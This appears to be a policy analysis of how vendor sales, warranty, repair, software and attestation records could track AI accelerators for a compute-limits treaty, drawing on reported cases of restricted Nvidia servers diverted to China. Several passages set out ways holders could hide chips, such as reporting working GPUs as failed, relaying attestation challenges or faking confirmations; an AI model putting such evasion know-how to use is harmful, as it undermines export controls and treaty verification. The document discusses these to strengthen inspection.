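Resale has the same problem. Dell lets owners transfer a warranty with a server and asks them to record the transfer. An honest second-hand buyer has a reason to record it because that makes repairs easier to get, but a buyer in a country where the server isn't allowed gains nothing by telling Dell where it is.

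Vendors also don't always have a good record of the first sale. Under its warranty terms, HPE may ask for proof of purchase before providing service, which would be unnecessary if its own files always showed who had bought a machine and when. In its product manuals, Supermicro tells owners to contact their distributor first about problems during the warranty period. If the distributor solves the problem from its own stock, Supermicro may learn about it late or not at all.

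### What a support contract lists

Operators of expensive servers often pay for support beyond the basic warranty, such as a technician who arrives within four hours. Some support contracts list the serial number of every machine they cover. When the customer reports a fault, the vendor asks for the serial number and checks it against the contract, because otherwise a customer could pay for support on ten servers and use it for a hundred.

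This kind of contract gives an inspector a list of servers that someone reviews at each renewal. If an operator had 1,000 servers under contract last year and renews for 900, the vendor can ask what happened to the other 100. There are many innocent explanations, such as scrapping the servers, deciding that older machines aren't worth the fee, or hiring a cheaper maintenance company. Renewal also doesn't prove that the operator still has the servers, because it only requires payment. An operator who had sold 100 servers to a smuggler could keep paying for their support.

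Other contracts cover a site or a customer's whole computing environment. HPE sells this type of support as Complete Care. The contract may include an equipment list, but when the price depends on the size of the installation, neither side loses much if the list is out of date. The vendor may not learn a machine's serial number until the machine breaks down. A contract that covers "the Johor data centre" is therefore little more useful for an inventory than an estimate of how many servers are there.

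The address in a support contract is usually more reliable than the one on an invoice. An invoice can go to a head office or a purchasing agent on another continent, but a vendor that promises a four-hour response has to know where to send the technician and has to keep spare parts nearby. However, the vendor tests the address only when the customer calls for help, so a front company that never calls can give a false one.

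### Who knows the end customer

Nvidia sells the H100 in the table to the server maker, which sells it to the distributor. Nvidia's shipment record can therefore be accurate without naming the operator. When a GPU comes inside a server made by another company, the owner normally takes warranty problems to that company, so Nvidia may not hear from the operator later either.

Nvidia often knows more than its shipment records show. Its sales staff deal directly with large customers, and when GPUs are scarce, it has to decide whose orders to fill first. It may know that an operator in Malaysia is expecting 10,000 GPUs through a certain server maker. But unless somebody links the order to serial numbers, Nvidia can't tell from the order which 10,000 GPUs the operator received. Nvidia's own DGX servers are easier to track because Nvidia sells support for them itself and sends the customer a certificate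 of entitlement.

The server maker is closer to the operator, but it may not know who the operator is when it sells through distributors. Manufacturers in many industries ask distributors to report who bought the goods, and they often give a discount for a named customer. This produces more records, but it also gives resellers a reason to name whichever customer gets the best price or the quickest delivery.

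The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, shows how far a server can end up from the buyer listed in the maker's records. Reporters went through hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank, in which companies had pledged servers as collateral for loans. The filings didn't mention Nvidia, but they listed the serial numbers of "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". The reporters looked these up in records on Supermicro's and Gigabyte's websites to find out which processors were inside.

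They identified nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most had H100s or H200s, and 28 had Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which the United States doesn't allow into China. Supermicro replied that it did not do business with these companies. That may well be true, since the Straits Times notes that such servers often pass through middlemen and distributors, so the company that ends up with them may not appear in Supermicro's sales records.

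The lookups succeeded because a website could provide a server's configuration from its serial number, within seconds and without the owner's cooperation. The reporters did not have access to the sales file, which could show who had bought each server. If all 400 servers had eight GPUs each, they would hold about 3,200 GPUs, roughly four times the number of H100s needed to reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a month.

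### Operators that do their own repairs

Vendors have fewer records of the largest operators' hardware. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google buy many of their servers directly from contract manufacturers such as Quanta and Foxconn, often to their own designs. Nvidia told investors in early 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, which is too large a share to treat as an exception.

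These companies employ their own technicians and keep spare parts on site. When a GPU fails, a technician can swap in a spare within minutes and send the broken one back later in a batch. The manufacturer may never learn which server the failed module came from or which one the spare went into. An operator may also negotiate a discount in place of a normal warranty, which leaves the manufacturer little need to track individual units after delivery.

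The operator still has this information, and its records are probably better than any vendor's. A company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs needs to know which rack each one is in so that its technicians can find the broken ones. But the operator is the party that inspectors want to check, and for the biggest fleets, vendors' files may contain little about anything after the delivery date.

Large operators are easier to account for in one respect. They buy in bulk directly from a few suppliers, so Nvidia and the contract manufacturer both know where the modules were going. Small buyers also have thin records, in their case because they buy through a chain of resellers, and they are harder to find.

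### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, journalists publicly tested one manufacturer's records. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Business Times, the company Shanghai Shuoyao pledged computer equipment for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The bank's filings listed a serial number belonging to a GB300 NVL72, the 72-GPU rack, and listed its location as a Shanghai data centre. The site is linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled the data-centre company Megaspeed.

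Bloomberg traced the number to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, through a public warranty database, according to a secondhand account in Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte then searched its own files. At a press conference on 30 November, it said the serial numbers matched equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The company said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it didn't know how this had happened.

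Bloomberg published on a Friday, and Gigabyte had traced the rack by the following Monday. *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, adds that the rack was a sample machine and that Gigabyte said it had obtained American permission before exporting it. A registry would need to include samples, which a company might leave out of its sales figures. This sample had a serial number that outsiders could look up.

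Gigabyte's records identified only the first buyer, the Malaysian customer. Any resale would be recorded in that customer's files, and the sale after that in the next buyer's. Long chains are hard to trace even when most companies keep good records. If four companies in a chain each have a 90% chance of producing a usable record, the chance of tracing the unit all the way is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A company that took part in the diversion would be much less likely to produce a usable record.

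It is also not certain that the rack was in Shanghai. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report from the same day, says that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack was the one it had shipped to Malaysia. Matching serial numbers connect a loan document to a sale, but they can't rule out that the borrower copied the number from a rack that never left Malaysia, or pledged a machine it didn't have.

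The simplest explanation is still that the rack went to Shanghai. A lender asks for serial numbers so it can claim those specific machines if the borrower doesn't pay, which gives it good reason to check that they exist. The borrower has a reason to identify its equipment correctly because it wants the loan, even if the equipment is illegal to export. This gives loan filings an advantage over warranty registrations, where a holder of diverted hardware gains little by being truthful. An inspector could settle the matter by reading the serial numbers of the rack and its 72 GPUs on site.

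Dates in the manufacturer's records can matter as much as names. In April 2024, according to AsiaOne, Reuters found that Chinese organisations had bought restricted Nvidia chips from local resellers after Washington tightened its rules in November 2023. The chips were in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the servers before the rules changed. Given the serial numbers, the makers could have looked up when each server shipped. A server that shipped in January 2024 can't have been in a reseller's stock before the change, while one that shipped in October 2023 might have been, though the date wouldn't show when it entered China.

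### GPUs without a serial number

An October 2026 case had the opposite difficulty. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 GPUs in the company's network but could not say where they physically were. That many GPUs would fill four ordinary eight-GPU servers and be about as fast as 70 H100s, more than four times the MIRI draft's limit for a cluster outside monitored facilities.

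American rules bar B300s from China, so knowing that a GPU there is a B300 is enough to suspect a violation. The model doesn't identify the seller, because Nvidia has sold many B300s. Nvidia's sales files list serial numbers and customers, but not the network addresses that the GPUs will have years later. An investigator would need the GPU's serial number, or its UUID if Nvidia keeps a list matching the two, and someone observing a network from outside usually can't read either.

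The GPUs' presence in the network also doesn't show who owns them. A telecoms company carries other people's traffic and may rent space to other firms, so the servers could belong to a customer. In the Shanghai case, Gigabyte could answer within days because the loan filing gave a serial number, a borrower and an address.

### Tracing a unit and noticing that one has gone

Sales and warranty records are good for tracing, which means working back from a found unit to the buyer it was shipped to. Tracing requires only a single serial number and records that are accurate about the past. Noticing that a unit has gone missing is a different task, because there is no serial number to start from. The vendor or inspector has to expect some sign from every unit and notice when one unit's sign is missing.

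Gigabyte's files apparently contained no such sign. The company made its statement about a year after the shipment, and only because a bank had filed a document and journalists had read it. The rack's size didn't help either, although The Business Times notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once said these systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Gigabyte had required written assurances against diversion, but TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a vendor can't tell from a customer's signed pledge where a rack ends up, and that serial numbers often help only afterwards.

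A year is long enough for the rack to exceed the limit on training runs in the MIRI draft treaty. Its 72 GPUs are about as fast as 180 H100s. At half speed, they would take a little over four months to perform the 10²⁴ operations that the draft allows.

Ordinary warranty records are a poor way to detect diverted chips because vendors normally hear nothing about most of the chips they sell. Suppose a vendor has sold 100,000 GPUs and buyers have diverted 1,000 of them. The new holders never contact the vendor, and 10% of the other 99,000 GPUs come up in a support request during the year. The vendor has then heard nothing about 90,100 GPUs, made up of the 1,000 diverted ones and 89,100 others. Diverted GPUs are 1.1% of this group, compared with 1.0% of all the GPUs sold, so a year of records gives the vendor almost no better idea of where to look.

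The result changes if the vendor asks all owners to confirm once a year that they still have their GPUs. Suppose honest owners confirm 98% of their units and nobody confirms the diverted ones. The unconfirmed group shrinks to 2,980 GPUs, a third of them diverted, and inspectors could visit these first. But a smuggler's front company could easily send a false confirmation, so each confirmation would have to include something that only a person with the GPU could provide, or be backed up by a visit.

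Vendors have had little commercial reason to ask where their servers end up. Once a customer has paid, a missing server costs the vendor nothing and may save it money on warranty repairs. This is starting to change under political pressure. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its technology, according to The Straits Times. Voltgrid News reports that Gigabyte said it would check its customers' origins and shareholders. Those checks might stop some improper sales, but they wouldn't reveal where a server went after a legitimate one.

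Tracing can still help reveal other losses. AsiaOne reports that Gigabyte believes it sent further small shipments to the same Malaysian customer after the rack. Gigabyte's sales file should contain the serial numbers of everything in those shipments. An inspector could start with this customer, which already has questions to answer, and ask to see each machine on the list.

This works best against people who divert in bulk. Suppose each diverted unit has a 1% chance of turning up in a loan filing, an advertisement or a police raid, independently of the others. A buyer who diverts ten units has about a 10% chance of having at least one found, while a buyer who diverts 500 has a chance of over 99%. A single find would lead inspectors to the records of all the rest. Real finds tend to come in clusters, so 99% is too high for a buyer whose units all went to one well-hidden site.

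## What returns and repairs reveal

Vendors learn little about most accelerators after delivery, but owners have a reason to contact them when a unit breaks. To get a replacement, the owner has to identify the faulty unit and give an address for the new one. The vendor handles this through a return merchandise authorisation (RMA), which approves and records the return of a faulty unit for repair or replacement. For many accelerators, an RMA will give the vendor its first information since the sale about who has the unit and where it is.

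### An RMA step by step

The simplest case is a DGX, because Nvidia both makes and supports the server. Suppose one of the eight GPUs in a DGX H100 starts to fail.

The operator's staff first have to show that the GPU is the problem. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide to returning data-centre cards, asks customers to check the power cables, reseat the card, put a working card in its place and, if possible, try the suspect card in another machine. They also run two programs and send Nvidia the log files. One collects system information, including nvidia-smi output with the GPUs' serial numbers. The other, the Field Diagnostic, tests the GPU's arithmetic, data transfers and memory.

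Nvidia sets numerical thresholds for memory faults. Its data-centre GPUs have spare rows of memory to replace rows that go bad. Under Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a GPU can qualify for return if it has an uncorrectable error in a bank of memory where it has already replaced eight rows, or if it has replaced 512 rows in total. The GPU then sets a flag that management software can read, and the Field Diagnostic has to confirm it. An inspector could use the same flag to check an operator's claim that a GPU's memory failed. Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel, so some of them will recover from faults that would have led to the return of an older GPU, and those faults will not produce an RMA.

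To return a faulty unit, the customer opens a support case. The checklist in NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* includes the product number and the serial number or entitlement. According to NVIDIA, a return (RMA) starts only after a support engineer has confirmed the entitlement and established through troubleshooting that the customer needs one. NVIDIA ships a replacement, somebody swaps the parts, and the faulty unit goes back for repair or scrapping.

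| Step | What it adds to an inventory | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer finds a fault and sends logs | Evidence that the unit exists and was running on a certain date | The customer controls the computer that produces the logs |
| Vendor checks the entitlement | A claimant to compare with the declared holder | A front company can make the claim |
| Vendor ships a replacement | A new serial number, a date and an address that accepts deliveries | The address may be an office or a warehouse |
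| Technician swaps the parts | A change of serial number in one slot | If the operator's own staff do it, the vendor may not learn which slot |
| Customer returns the faulty unit | Proof that the unit has left the site | Some customers may keep faulty parts |
| Vendor repairs or scraps the unit | Whether the serial number can appear again | Somebody may salvage the chip from a scrapped board |

The return is the most convincing step because the module goes back to the company that built it, and Nvidia's repair staff would notice if a box contained a dummy.

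Repairs can also bring the vendor's staff to the site. The service manual for the DGX GB200 (NVIDIA, 2025) lists power supplies, their management modules and cache drives as parts that customers can replace. GPUs are not on the list, so customers have to ask Nvidia for help replacing them. DGX customers also agree to give Nvidia remote access to their systems, or access to the building, when it reasonably needs this for a repair. However, Nvidia offers site visits only in some places.

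When a company other than Nvidia built the server, the repair creates two sets of records. Under the terms of NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support* (2025), Nvidia helps diagnose a faulty GPU, but the customer must get the replacement through the server maker's RMA process. The server maker then knows which operator and server the module came from. If it sends the module to Nvidia under its own warranty, Nvidia may learn only the serial number and the server maker's name. An inspector would need both sets of records and could match them by serial number. Customers of this service must also register an installation address where applicable, so Nvidia may have a location even for machines it doesn't repair.

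### Spare, retained and refurbished units

Repairs are often more complicated than the simplest RMA, in which one serial number leaves the site and another arrives. Under Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the replacement may arrive before the customer has sent the faulty part back. The customer then has ten days to hand the old part to the carrier. Until that happens, a site with eight GPU slots has nine GPUs. If the customer misses the deadline without an extension or a waiver, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and sends an invoice. The customer then owns both modules, and a skilled repairer might be able to fix the faulty one.

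NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023), a datasheet, describes a paid service that lets customers keep faulty parts instead of returning them, because the memory might still contain sensitive data. The wider version of the service covers all components of a DGX A100 or H100, which presumably includes the GPUs, since their memory is in the same package as the processor. Military and intelligence agencies are obvious customers, and a rival would particularly want to account for those agencies' chips.

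A state could hide working accelerators by reporting them as failed and keeping them. For example, an operator with 100,000 GPUs, of which 5,000 really fail in a year, could report 5,780 failures, claim to have shredded them all, and keep the 780 that work. If those are H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month. The reported failure rate would rise only from 5% to 5.8%, which no inspector could call implausible. The operator would have to fake some diagnostic logs to get replacements from the vendor, but it could avoid this by buying them itself. A registry should therefore keep listing a failed unit until inspectors have seen it destroyed or the vendor has confirmed its return.

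Refurbished units complicate a registry because their serial numbers can reappear with a different customer. Nvidia's DGX terms allow it to use new or refurbished parts for repairs. Suppose module A fails in Malaysia in March, and Nvidia replaces it with module B. Nvidia then repairs A and sends it to a customer in Germany in June. A registry built from sales records would still list A in Malaysia, and it might not list B because nobody bought B. An inspector who found A in Germany would suspect diversion until somebody checked the repair file. If Nvidia gave A a new serial number after the repair, the registry would also need to link the old number to the new one.

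A repaired module can also return to the same operator and end up in a different server. The technician has already filled the original slot, so the module goes on a shelf until another GPU fails. The operator's total is still right, but the server maker's build records are wrong for two servers. Customers can also buy and manage their own stock of spares, according to NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services*.

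Even a correctly filed RMA may not correspond to one GPU. For a DGX, Nvidia decides whether to replace a part or the whole product. Replacing a whole DGX H100 changes eight GPU serial numbers, and replacing one of the two-GPU boards in a GB300 rack changes two, so counting RMAs will undercount the changes.

### How often accelerators fail

The value of repair records depends on how many accelerators need repair. Operators have published a good deal about failures that interrupt training, but they often resume training without replacing a GPU.

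The best-known example is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the run used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating failures in AI clusters, counts 466 interruptions for the same run and attributes 78% to hardware, but its total includes 47 planned stops. Applying 78% to the 419 unexpected interruptions gives about 327 caused by hardware.

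Newer figures from Meta are broken down by cause. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is about 0.84 interruptions per server per year, or 10.5 per 100 GPUs if each server has eight. Of 678 interruptions, 214 came from the GPUs themselves, mostly from their high-bandwidth memory, which works out to 3.3 per 100 GPUs per year. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, some of which were also GPUs. Counting all 122 as GPU faults would raise the 3.3 to 5.2.

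Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, studied 504 B200s that were training a model in late 2025. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and the GPU driver had reported an error code for ten of them. IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM's percentages refer to servers with eight GPUs, and each failure involved one GPU, 3% to 7.5% of the GPUs would fail each year.

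| System | What the count covers | As a yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions from any hardware | 13.5% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from the GPUs' own faults | 3.3% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | Failures with a GPU error code | 13% |
| IBM's AI clusters | Hardware failures, on the assumptions above | 3% to 7.5% |

These rates probably overstate replacements. Lablup classified each of the ten coded failures as one to handle by resetting the GPU, rebooting the server or restarting the job, so perhaps none led to an RMA. The same machine can also fail repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

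The gap between errors and replacements is even wider in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Errors in the links between GPUs occurred about every 6.9 hours, which would make nearly 3,000 over the whole period, yet the average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. Staff cleared many of the serious errors by resetting a GPU or rebooting a server, though one recovery took 23 hours. They replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare memory rows.

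On the other hand, counts of interruptions miss GPUs that fail while idle or during routine tests. A replacement rate of 5% a year is therefore a reasonable assumption for a worked example, but the real rate could easily be half or double that, and will vary with the GPU's age and model.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

If 5% of accelerators are replaced each year, an operator with 100,000 will replace 5,000, or about 417 a month. If the operator reports replacements a month late, the list will include about 417 units that have left and omit about 417 that have arrived. The total will still be correct, but inspectors who sample the list will find some of these outdated entries and have to investigate each one.

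The number of stale entries falls in proportion to the reporting delay, from about 96 with a one-week delay to 14 with a one-day delay. An operator with good inventory software could report each change automatically, but a repair that passes through a reseller, a server maker and Nvidia may take weeks to appear in all three companies' records.

Units away for repair need their own category in the inventory. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators whose repair times depended mainly on the schedules of the outside company that serviced them. If 5% of a stock of 100,000 units go for repair each year and spend an average of two months away, about 833 will be in repair at any time. That is enough to hide a serious violation, so inspectors can't accept "in repair" as an explanation for an empty slot without checking it. They would have to ask the vendor which units it has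 received.

If operators had ten days to return faulty parts, about 137 more would be waiting at the site. The site is likely to have many more spare GPUs than that. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity than their work requires to cope with GPU failures, or 5,000 to 20,000 extra GPUs for a system of 100,000. An inventory has to include these spares, whether they are in racks or in a storeroom.

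### Repair claims as a sample of hidden chips

Repair claims could also reveal undeclared accelerators. Hidden chips break down like any others, and if the holder sends one to the vendor, the vendor will record its serial number, which inspectors can compare with the declaration. The chips that fail are in effect a random sample of the hidden stock.

Let H be the number of hidden units, r the chance that a unit develops a fault during the year, and s the share of faults that the holder reports to the vendor. Each hidden unit then has a chance of rs of producing a claim. If the units behave independently, the chance that none of them does is

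(1 − rs)^H ≈ e^(−Hrs)

Suppose a holder has 10,000 hidden units, 5% of them develop a fault within a year, and the holder reports 1% of those faults. The expected number of claims is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, and the chance of no claim is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. At least one claim would therefore almost certainly reveal a stock this large within the year. If the holder reports no faults, there will be no claims, however many units there are.

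| Share of faults reported (s) | Chance of no claim, 780 hidden units | Chance of no claim, 10,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 68% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that each fault is reported independently, which overstates the chance of detection if one decision covers every unit. Different smugglers' customers might each decide for themselves whether to call the vendor, but a government running a secret data centre would give everyone the same order. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has banned all contact with the vendor, and a 10% chance that it has been careless and 1% of faults get reported. The average reporting share is then 0.1%, for which the table gives a 61% chance of no claim from 10,000 units. The true chance is just over 90%, because a ban would leave no claims for inspectors to find.

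For a warranty claim to reveal a hidden unit, someone must also notice a discrepancy. If the unit is missing from the state's declaration, its serial number is enough to show that. But if the state declared the unit at one site and secretly moved it to another, the declared holder could make the claim, collect the replacement and forward it to the second site, and the vendor would see an ordinary repair.

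For units that a state has declared and moved, a lack of claims may be more informative, because replicas don't break down as real GPUs do. A site with 10,000 GPUs and a 5% annual fault rate should have about 500 faults a year, and if it normally reports half of them, the vendor should receive about 250 claims. A year with no claims from the whole site would be extraordinary and would justify a visit, although a lack of claims for a single GPU means almost nothing. The comparison works only if the machines are supposed to be running, rather than still in their boxes, and the operator depends on the vendor for repairs instead of doing them all itself.

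### Repairs in China without Nvidia

For restricted Nvidia chips in China, the reporting share is probably close to zero. In November 2025, after American prosecutors charged four people with smuggling GPUs to China, Nvidia's spokesman said the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products, according to TechSpot. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, explains that Nvidia can't legally provide repairs or replacement parts for these products in China. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU that is under warranty.

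Other companies have taken over the work. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen small firms in China were offering repairs by July 2025, mostly for H100s and A100s. One of the two had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company that handled up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The second firm could repair up to 200 a month. They found faults in circuit boards and memory, repaired fans and replaced broken parts. Buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China.

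The volume of repairs gives a very rough idea of how many chips are in use. At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, depending on use and maintenance. The two firms' customers would therefore have about 17,000 GPUs if each needs a repair every two years, or 42,000 if each needs one every five years. At the 5% fault rate used above, they would have 168,000. The firms may have been working below capacity, and the calculation leaves out their ten or so competitors.

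The chips that independent shops repair in China can't all have been smuggled. Nvidia had sold the A100 for more than two years before the United States banned its export to China in September 2022. Chinese companies that bought A100s legally before then also have to use independent repairers, so the vendor's records don't cover repairs to their chips or to smuggled ones.

Independent repairs also make the identifiers less reliable. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) features Chinese repairers who remove working parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs and build them into cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. It also features somebody in the United States who buys graphics cards, strips them and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies. A processor moved to a new board keeps only the number fused into its silicon. An inventory should therefore keep an entry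 open after the board dies and close it only when the processor is destroyed.

### Refusing service or learning from claims

Nvidia makes restricted chips more expensive to run by refusing to repair them, but it also gives up the chance to find out where they are. The added cost appears to be small. The second Shenzhen firm charged about 10% of a GPU's original price for a repair. If 5% of GPUs need a repair each year, the average annual cost per GPU is 0.5% of its purchase price. If every GPU needs a repair every two years, the average annual cost is 5%. Downtime and botched repairs would add to this, but are unlikely to make an operator abandon a data centre.

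Market prices support this view. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000. For a server with eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, several times the $1,400 to $2,800 that the first repair firm charged in 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the repairers' customers evidently consider repairs worth paying for.

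If no hidden GPU were ever repaired and 5% failed each year, a hidden stock of 10,000 would still have about 8,600 working units after three years. Refusing repairs may have more effect on the newest systems. The Shenzhen firms mostly repaired H100s and A100s, and a liquid-cooled rack of 72 connected GPUs is presumably much harder to fix without the maker's parts and tools.

Offering service to everyone might not reveal much either. Each claim would give the vendor a serial number, a contact and an address. But after the first claim led to an investigation, other holders would stop making them. A government with a secret stock would never make one, since independent repairs are cheap. The vendor would also be keeping illegally exported chips working, which the United States would have to change its rules to allow.

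Vendors could collect some of this information without repairing anything. A support desk that asks for the serial number before checking entitlement could record every request it refuses, and an agreement could require vendors to report these requests. This would yield little once holders knew about it, but it would also cost little. There is a stronger case for restoring service to A100s that Chinese companies bought lawfully before the ban. Their owners have less reason to hide, and each owner that registered for repairs would reduce the number of unexplained chips.

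China's independent repairers probably have the most useful records. They have handled the chips that are missing from Nvidia's files, they need to know whom to bill, and they may have noted serial numbers to keep customers' modules apart. The firms that spoke to Reuters withheld their names because they didn't want attention from either government, so they are unlikely to volunteer this information. But if China joined an agreement, it could require them to report the serial number of every accelerator they repair.

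## Drivers, firmware and devices that report on themselves

Vendors learn from repair claims only about accelerators that have broken down. Working accelerators still need software, much of it from the company that designed the chip. But software updates don't let Nvidia keep track of its GPUs, because an operator can install drivers and firmware on thousands of them without identifying any. Nvidia gets regular reports on a particular GPU only if the owner enrols it in a monitoring service.

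### Four kinds of contact with the vendor

A driver is the program that lets a server's operating system use a GPU. Firmware is software stored on the device itself. A software licence permits a customer to use a paid program. Enrolment adds a machine to a monitoring service, which for Nvidia's GPUs is called Fleet Intelligence.

| Contact | Record tied to one unit | Account | Offline or from a copy |
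|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading a driver | No; at most a network address and a time | Not needed | Works |
| Updating firmware | Rarely; some vendors check a server's entitlement first | Depends on the vendor | Works once somebody has the file |
| Holding a software licence | Sometimes; often just a number of GPUs | Needed | Often works, with a licence server on the customer's own network |
| Enrolling in Fleet Intelligence | Yes, with serial number and UUID | Needed | Doesn't work; without a connection, data stays on the customer's disk |

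Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, a guide for Ubuntu servers, shows how little a driver download reveals. The operator adds Nvidia's software repository with three commands, none of which requires a login, or uses a local copy of the repository instead. A hidden data centre with 10,000 GPUs could run on a single download made in another country. The driver doesn't expire, so the operator never has to download another.

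Firmware is sometimes harder to get. HPE, for example, restricts some of its server firmware to customers with a valid warranty or support contract, so it can link a download to a particular warranty or contract. But a customer who has the file can install it on any number of servers of the same model, including ones with no internet connection.

Licences are more likely to produce a useful record. For example, customers activate the software that comes with an H100 card by giving Nvidia the card's serial number. But nobody needs a paid licence to train a model, because Nvidia gives away CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, and the most widely used training frameworks are also free.

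Enrolment is the only one of the four that routinely identifies each GPU and its holder. According to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, a customer needs an Nvidia account and must submit an application for Nvidia to review. The customer then creates a token and uses it to enrol each server. The server exchanges the token for credentials that it uses whenever it sends data, according to *Usage*, Nvidia's manual for the monitoring software. Nvidia can therefore link every report to a customer account.

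### How attestation works

Since nvidia-smi runs on the operator's computer, anyone with administrator rights could alter the software to show a different serial number. Attestation avoids this weakness because the GPU signs its reply with a secret key that the operator can't read. It works in six steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own private key, which stays inside the hardware.
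2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate carries Nvidia's signature and confirms that the key belongs to a genuine GPU. Nvidia makes these certificates available through a public web service.
3. The verifier, which is the computer doing the checking, sends the GPU a challenge containing a random number, called a nonce, that it has never used before.
4. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, producing short codes that would change if anyone altered them. It signs these measurements together with the nonce.
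5. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature, and confirms that the reply contains the right nonce.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware version. It also checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificate, for instance because somebody extracted the key.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old reply. If yesterday's nonce was 481 and today's is 907, yesterday's reply contains the wrong number. Changing it to 907 would invalidate the signature, and the operator can't produce a new signature without the GPU's key.

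In Fleet Intelligence, the verifier is Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Other companies can run the check themselves, but they need data from Nvidia to finish it. Intel offers a verifier that can check a GPU's evidence locally and gets the reference values and the certificate's status from Nvidia. A rival state could run the check on its own computer, but it would still depend on Nvidia to know which firmware is genuine and which keys are compromised.

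### What a signed reply proves

A successful attestation proves that a genuine GPU holding a particular key answered the verifier's challenge, and that its firmware matched an approved version. This would have exposed the replicas allegedly used in the Supermicro case, because a replica can carry a copied serial number but can't sign a new challenge. Each GPU signs with a different key, so an operator that declares 1,000 GPUs needs 1,000 genuine ones to give valid replies if inspectors challenge them all.

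Those GPUs don't have to be in the building. An operator could receive the challenge in Malaysia, forward it to a GPU in Shanghai, and send back a signed reply that would pass every cryptographic check. An on-site inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks before issuing the challenge, but a remote verifier needs other evidence of location.

A reply also doesn't identify who controls the GPU. The GPU would reply in the same way after it changed owners, or while a customer in another country rented it. Replies don't show how many other GPUs exist, either. Even if 10,000 declared GPUs all attest successfully, another 10,000 could exist that nobody has declared or challenged.

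Attestation doesn't automatically confirm the serial number either. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a reference page for programmers, lists the attestation results that Fleet Intelligence returns for each GPU. They include "ueid", the standard abbreviation for a device's universal identifier, but not the serial number, which the inventory report lists separately. An operator who modified the monitoring software might therefore be able to send a valid signature from one GPU with the serial number of another. Nvidia could detect this if its factory records link each chip's key to the serial number of its module, so a registry should store both.

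### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. In a May 2026 post, NVIDIA described the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data without changing the server's settings. The service is free, and its main commercial purpose is maintenance. It warns operators about overheating, memory errors and idle GPUs.

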